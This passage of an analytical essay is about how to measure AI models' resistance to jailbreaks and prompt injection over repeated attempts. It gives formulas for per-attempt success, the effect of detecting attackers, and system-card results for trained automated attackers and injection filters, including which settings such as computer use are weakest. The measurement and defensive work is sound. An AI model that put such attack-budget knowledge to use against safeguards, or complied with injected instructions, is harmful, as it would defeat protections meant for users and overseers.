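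The same formula applies to differences between targets, and their effect can be large. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, repeatedly sent 100 harmful requests to several models without using any attack. GPT-4o complied at least once with 7% of the requests within 5 tries and with 11% within 80. If every request had the same chance of succeeding on every try, the 80-try figure would have been about 69%.

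For an attacker who learns, the chance changes from one attempt to the next. Write *hᵢ* for the chance that attempt *i* succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of success within *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

*hᵢ* rises as the attacker learns, but it falls when some targets are easier than others, because the easy ones are breached early and later attempts are mostly against the harder ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. These rates imply that *hᵢ* averages about 3.9% over attempts 2 to 10 and 0.65% over attempts 11 to 100. Assuming that every attempt had the same 4.7% chance as the first would have predicted a success rate of 99% after 100 attempts.

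Attackers may also have to stop because someone notices them. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of exposing the attacker and ending the attack. The chance of ever succeeding is then

p / (p + (1 − p) · d).

With *p* at one in 10,000 and *d* at 1%, the chance that an attacker succeeds before being detected is only about 1%, however many times they are willing to try. Detecting even one in 100 failures therefore helps a great deal. But an attacker who can open new accounts, or rehearse on their own copy of the agent, may get many attempts before risking detection.

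### What system cards report for one attempt and for many

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes how the company tested the model, gives results from two prompt-injection tests. The first uses Gray Swan's list of 1,804 attacks, which are the same for every model. The second uses an automated attacker, also built by Gray Swan, that makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained this attacker on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones.

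| Model, with reasoning | Fixed list, 1 attempt | Fixed list, 10 attempts | Fixed list, 15 attempts | Trained attacker, successful attempts | Trained attacker, scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 looks several times safer than Opus 5 on the fixed list, but more than three times worse per attempt against the trained attacker. The non-coding tasks on the fixed list don't explain this reversal, because in coding alone the list's attacks breached Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

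One possible explanation is that the older Opus 4.8 sometimes answers in place of Fable 5.1. This happens when a filter for dangerous cyber or biology content triggers, as it did in about half of the coding runs on the fixed list. These handovers could have helped the trained attacker, because it had practiced on earlier Claude models. On the fixed list, though, they made no noticeable difference to the success rate.

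The table shows the models without their injection defense, a filter that inspects tool results. With the filter on, the trained attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05% of attempts, a 78% reduction. The number of scenarios with at least one breach fell by 42%, from 31 to 18. The filter therefore hinders an attacker who can try 200 times much less than one who gets a single attempt. As in the earlier results for Opus 5, the successes clustered in certain scenarios.

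Results for the same model also change when the test does. The Decoder, citing Opus 5's own system card, reported a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. The trained attacker's results against Opus 5 with reasoning also rose. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios in the earlier card, compared with 2.68% of attempts and 27 scenarios in the September card. Both cards use the same model name, so this increase presumably comes from a stronger attacker or different test settings.

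The task matters at least as much as the number of attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that no attack on the older Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. Computer use was also the weakest area for Fable 5.1 on the fixed list, with an attack success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts.

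Anthropic warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also calls its own trained-attacker tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact task and risk detection with every attempt. Both points seem right, and they shift the estimate in opposite directions. The trained attacker gets an unrealistic advantage from practicing on the test scenarios, but it is handicapped by never having practiced on the newest model. According to the card for Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test Anthropic reports.

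### Which number should a developer publish?

In the running example, the stack's average breach rate is 0.125%, but an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on which attacks they send. Within ten attempts, an attacker who draws from the usual mix succeeds 1.2% of the time, and one who sends only hard attacks succeeds 74% of the time. Half of the attackers who use the usual mix get through within 554 attempts, and half of those who send only hard attacks get through within six.

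An estimate can be averaged over a threat model, which describes who attacks, how and how often. The best argument for averaging is that decisions about money and deployment depend on expected harm, and a worst-case figure can't give the expected number of breaches. Worst cases also make it hard to compare defenses, because some attack probably works on almost any of them. The weakness of averaging is that someone has to guess the mix of attackers and attacks, such as the fraction of hostile users in SCARCE. The mix will also change if attackers hear that a certain technique works.

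Security engineers often measure a defense by the effort needed to breach it, because an imperfect defense can still succeed if attacking it costs more than the attacker stands to gain. If each attempt costs ten cents and one in 10,000 succeeds, a breach costs $1,000 on average. That could deter someone who wants to steal a $50 gift card, but not someone who is after a company's customer database. Unlike the average number of breaches, the average cost of a breach doesn't depend on how many attackers there are.

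Effort is difficult to measure, though. A red team that gives up after 40 hours shows only that it needed more than 40 hours. If some attackers would never succeed, the average effort is infinite, so a tester should instead report how many succeed within a given amount of effort. The effort needed for the first breach may also be a poor predictor of the effort needed for the second, because other people can copy a working attack almost effortlessly once it is public.

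Reporting a separate rate for each kind of attacker and budget spares the tester from guessing how common each kind of attacker is, and makes results comparable. Luo and Han fix the number of queries at 5, 15, 36 or 80, depending on the group of attacks, and count a harmful request as a success for the attacker if any of those queries works. Every attack in a group gets the same budget, so an attack with many variants gets fewer tries with each. They chose the budgets to reflect the cost of queries and the risk of detection. The budget can greatly affect the measured rate. With no attack, the old Vicuna model complied with 58% of harmful requests within 5 queries and 98% within 80.

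However, a budget doesn't make the attacker adaptive. Luo and Han's best combination of defenses reduced attack success by 97% on average, but they had selected attacks that worked on undefended models. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defenses, but argue that choosing attacks to beat each defense could look like cherry-picking and that testing every attack against every defense would take too many resources. The 97% therefore applies to attackers who don't know which defenses they face.

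Of these options, rates by attacker and budget are probably the most useful to publish, because readers can calculate much of the rest from them but can't recover the separate rates from an average. Readers with their own estimate of the mix of attackers can take a weighted average, and those interested in effort can look up the budget at which half the attackers succeed. For Fable 5.1 in coding tasks without the injection filter, this would mean reporting both a 0.3% success rate for 15 attempts from a fixed list and breaches in 31 of 40 scenarios for 200 attempts by an attacker trained on those scenarios.
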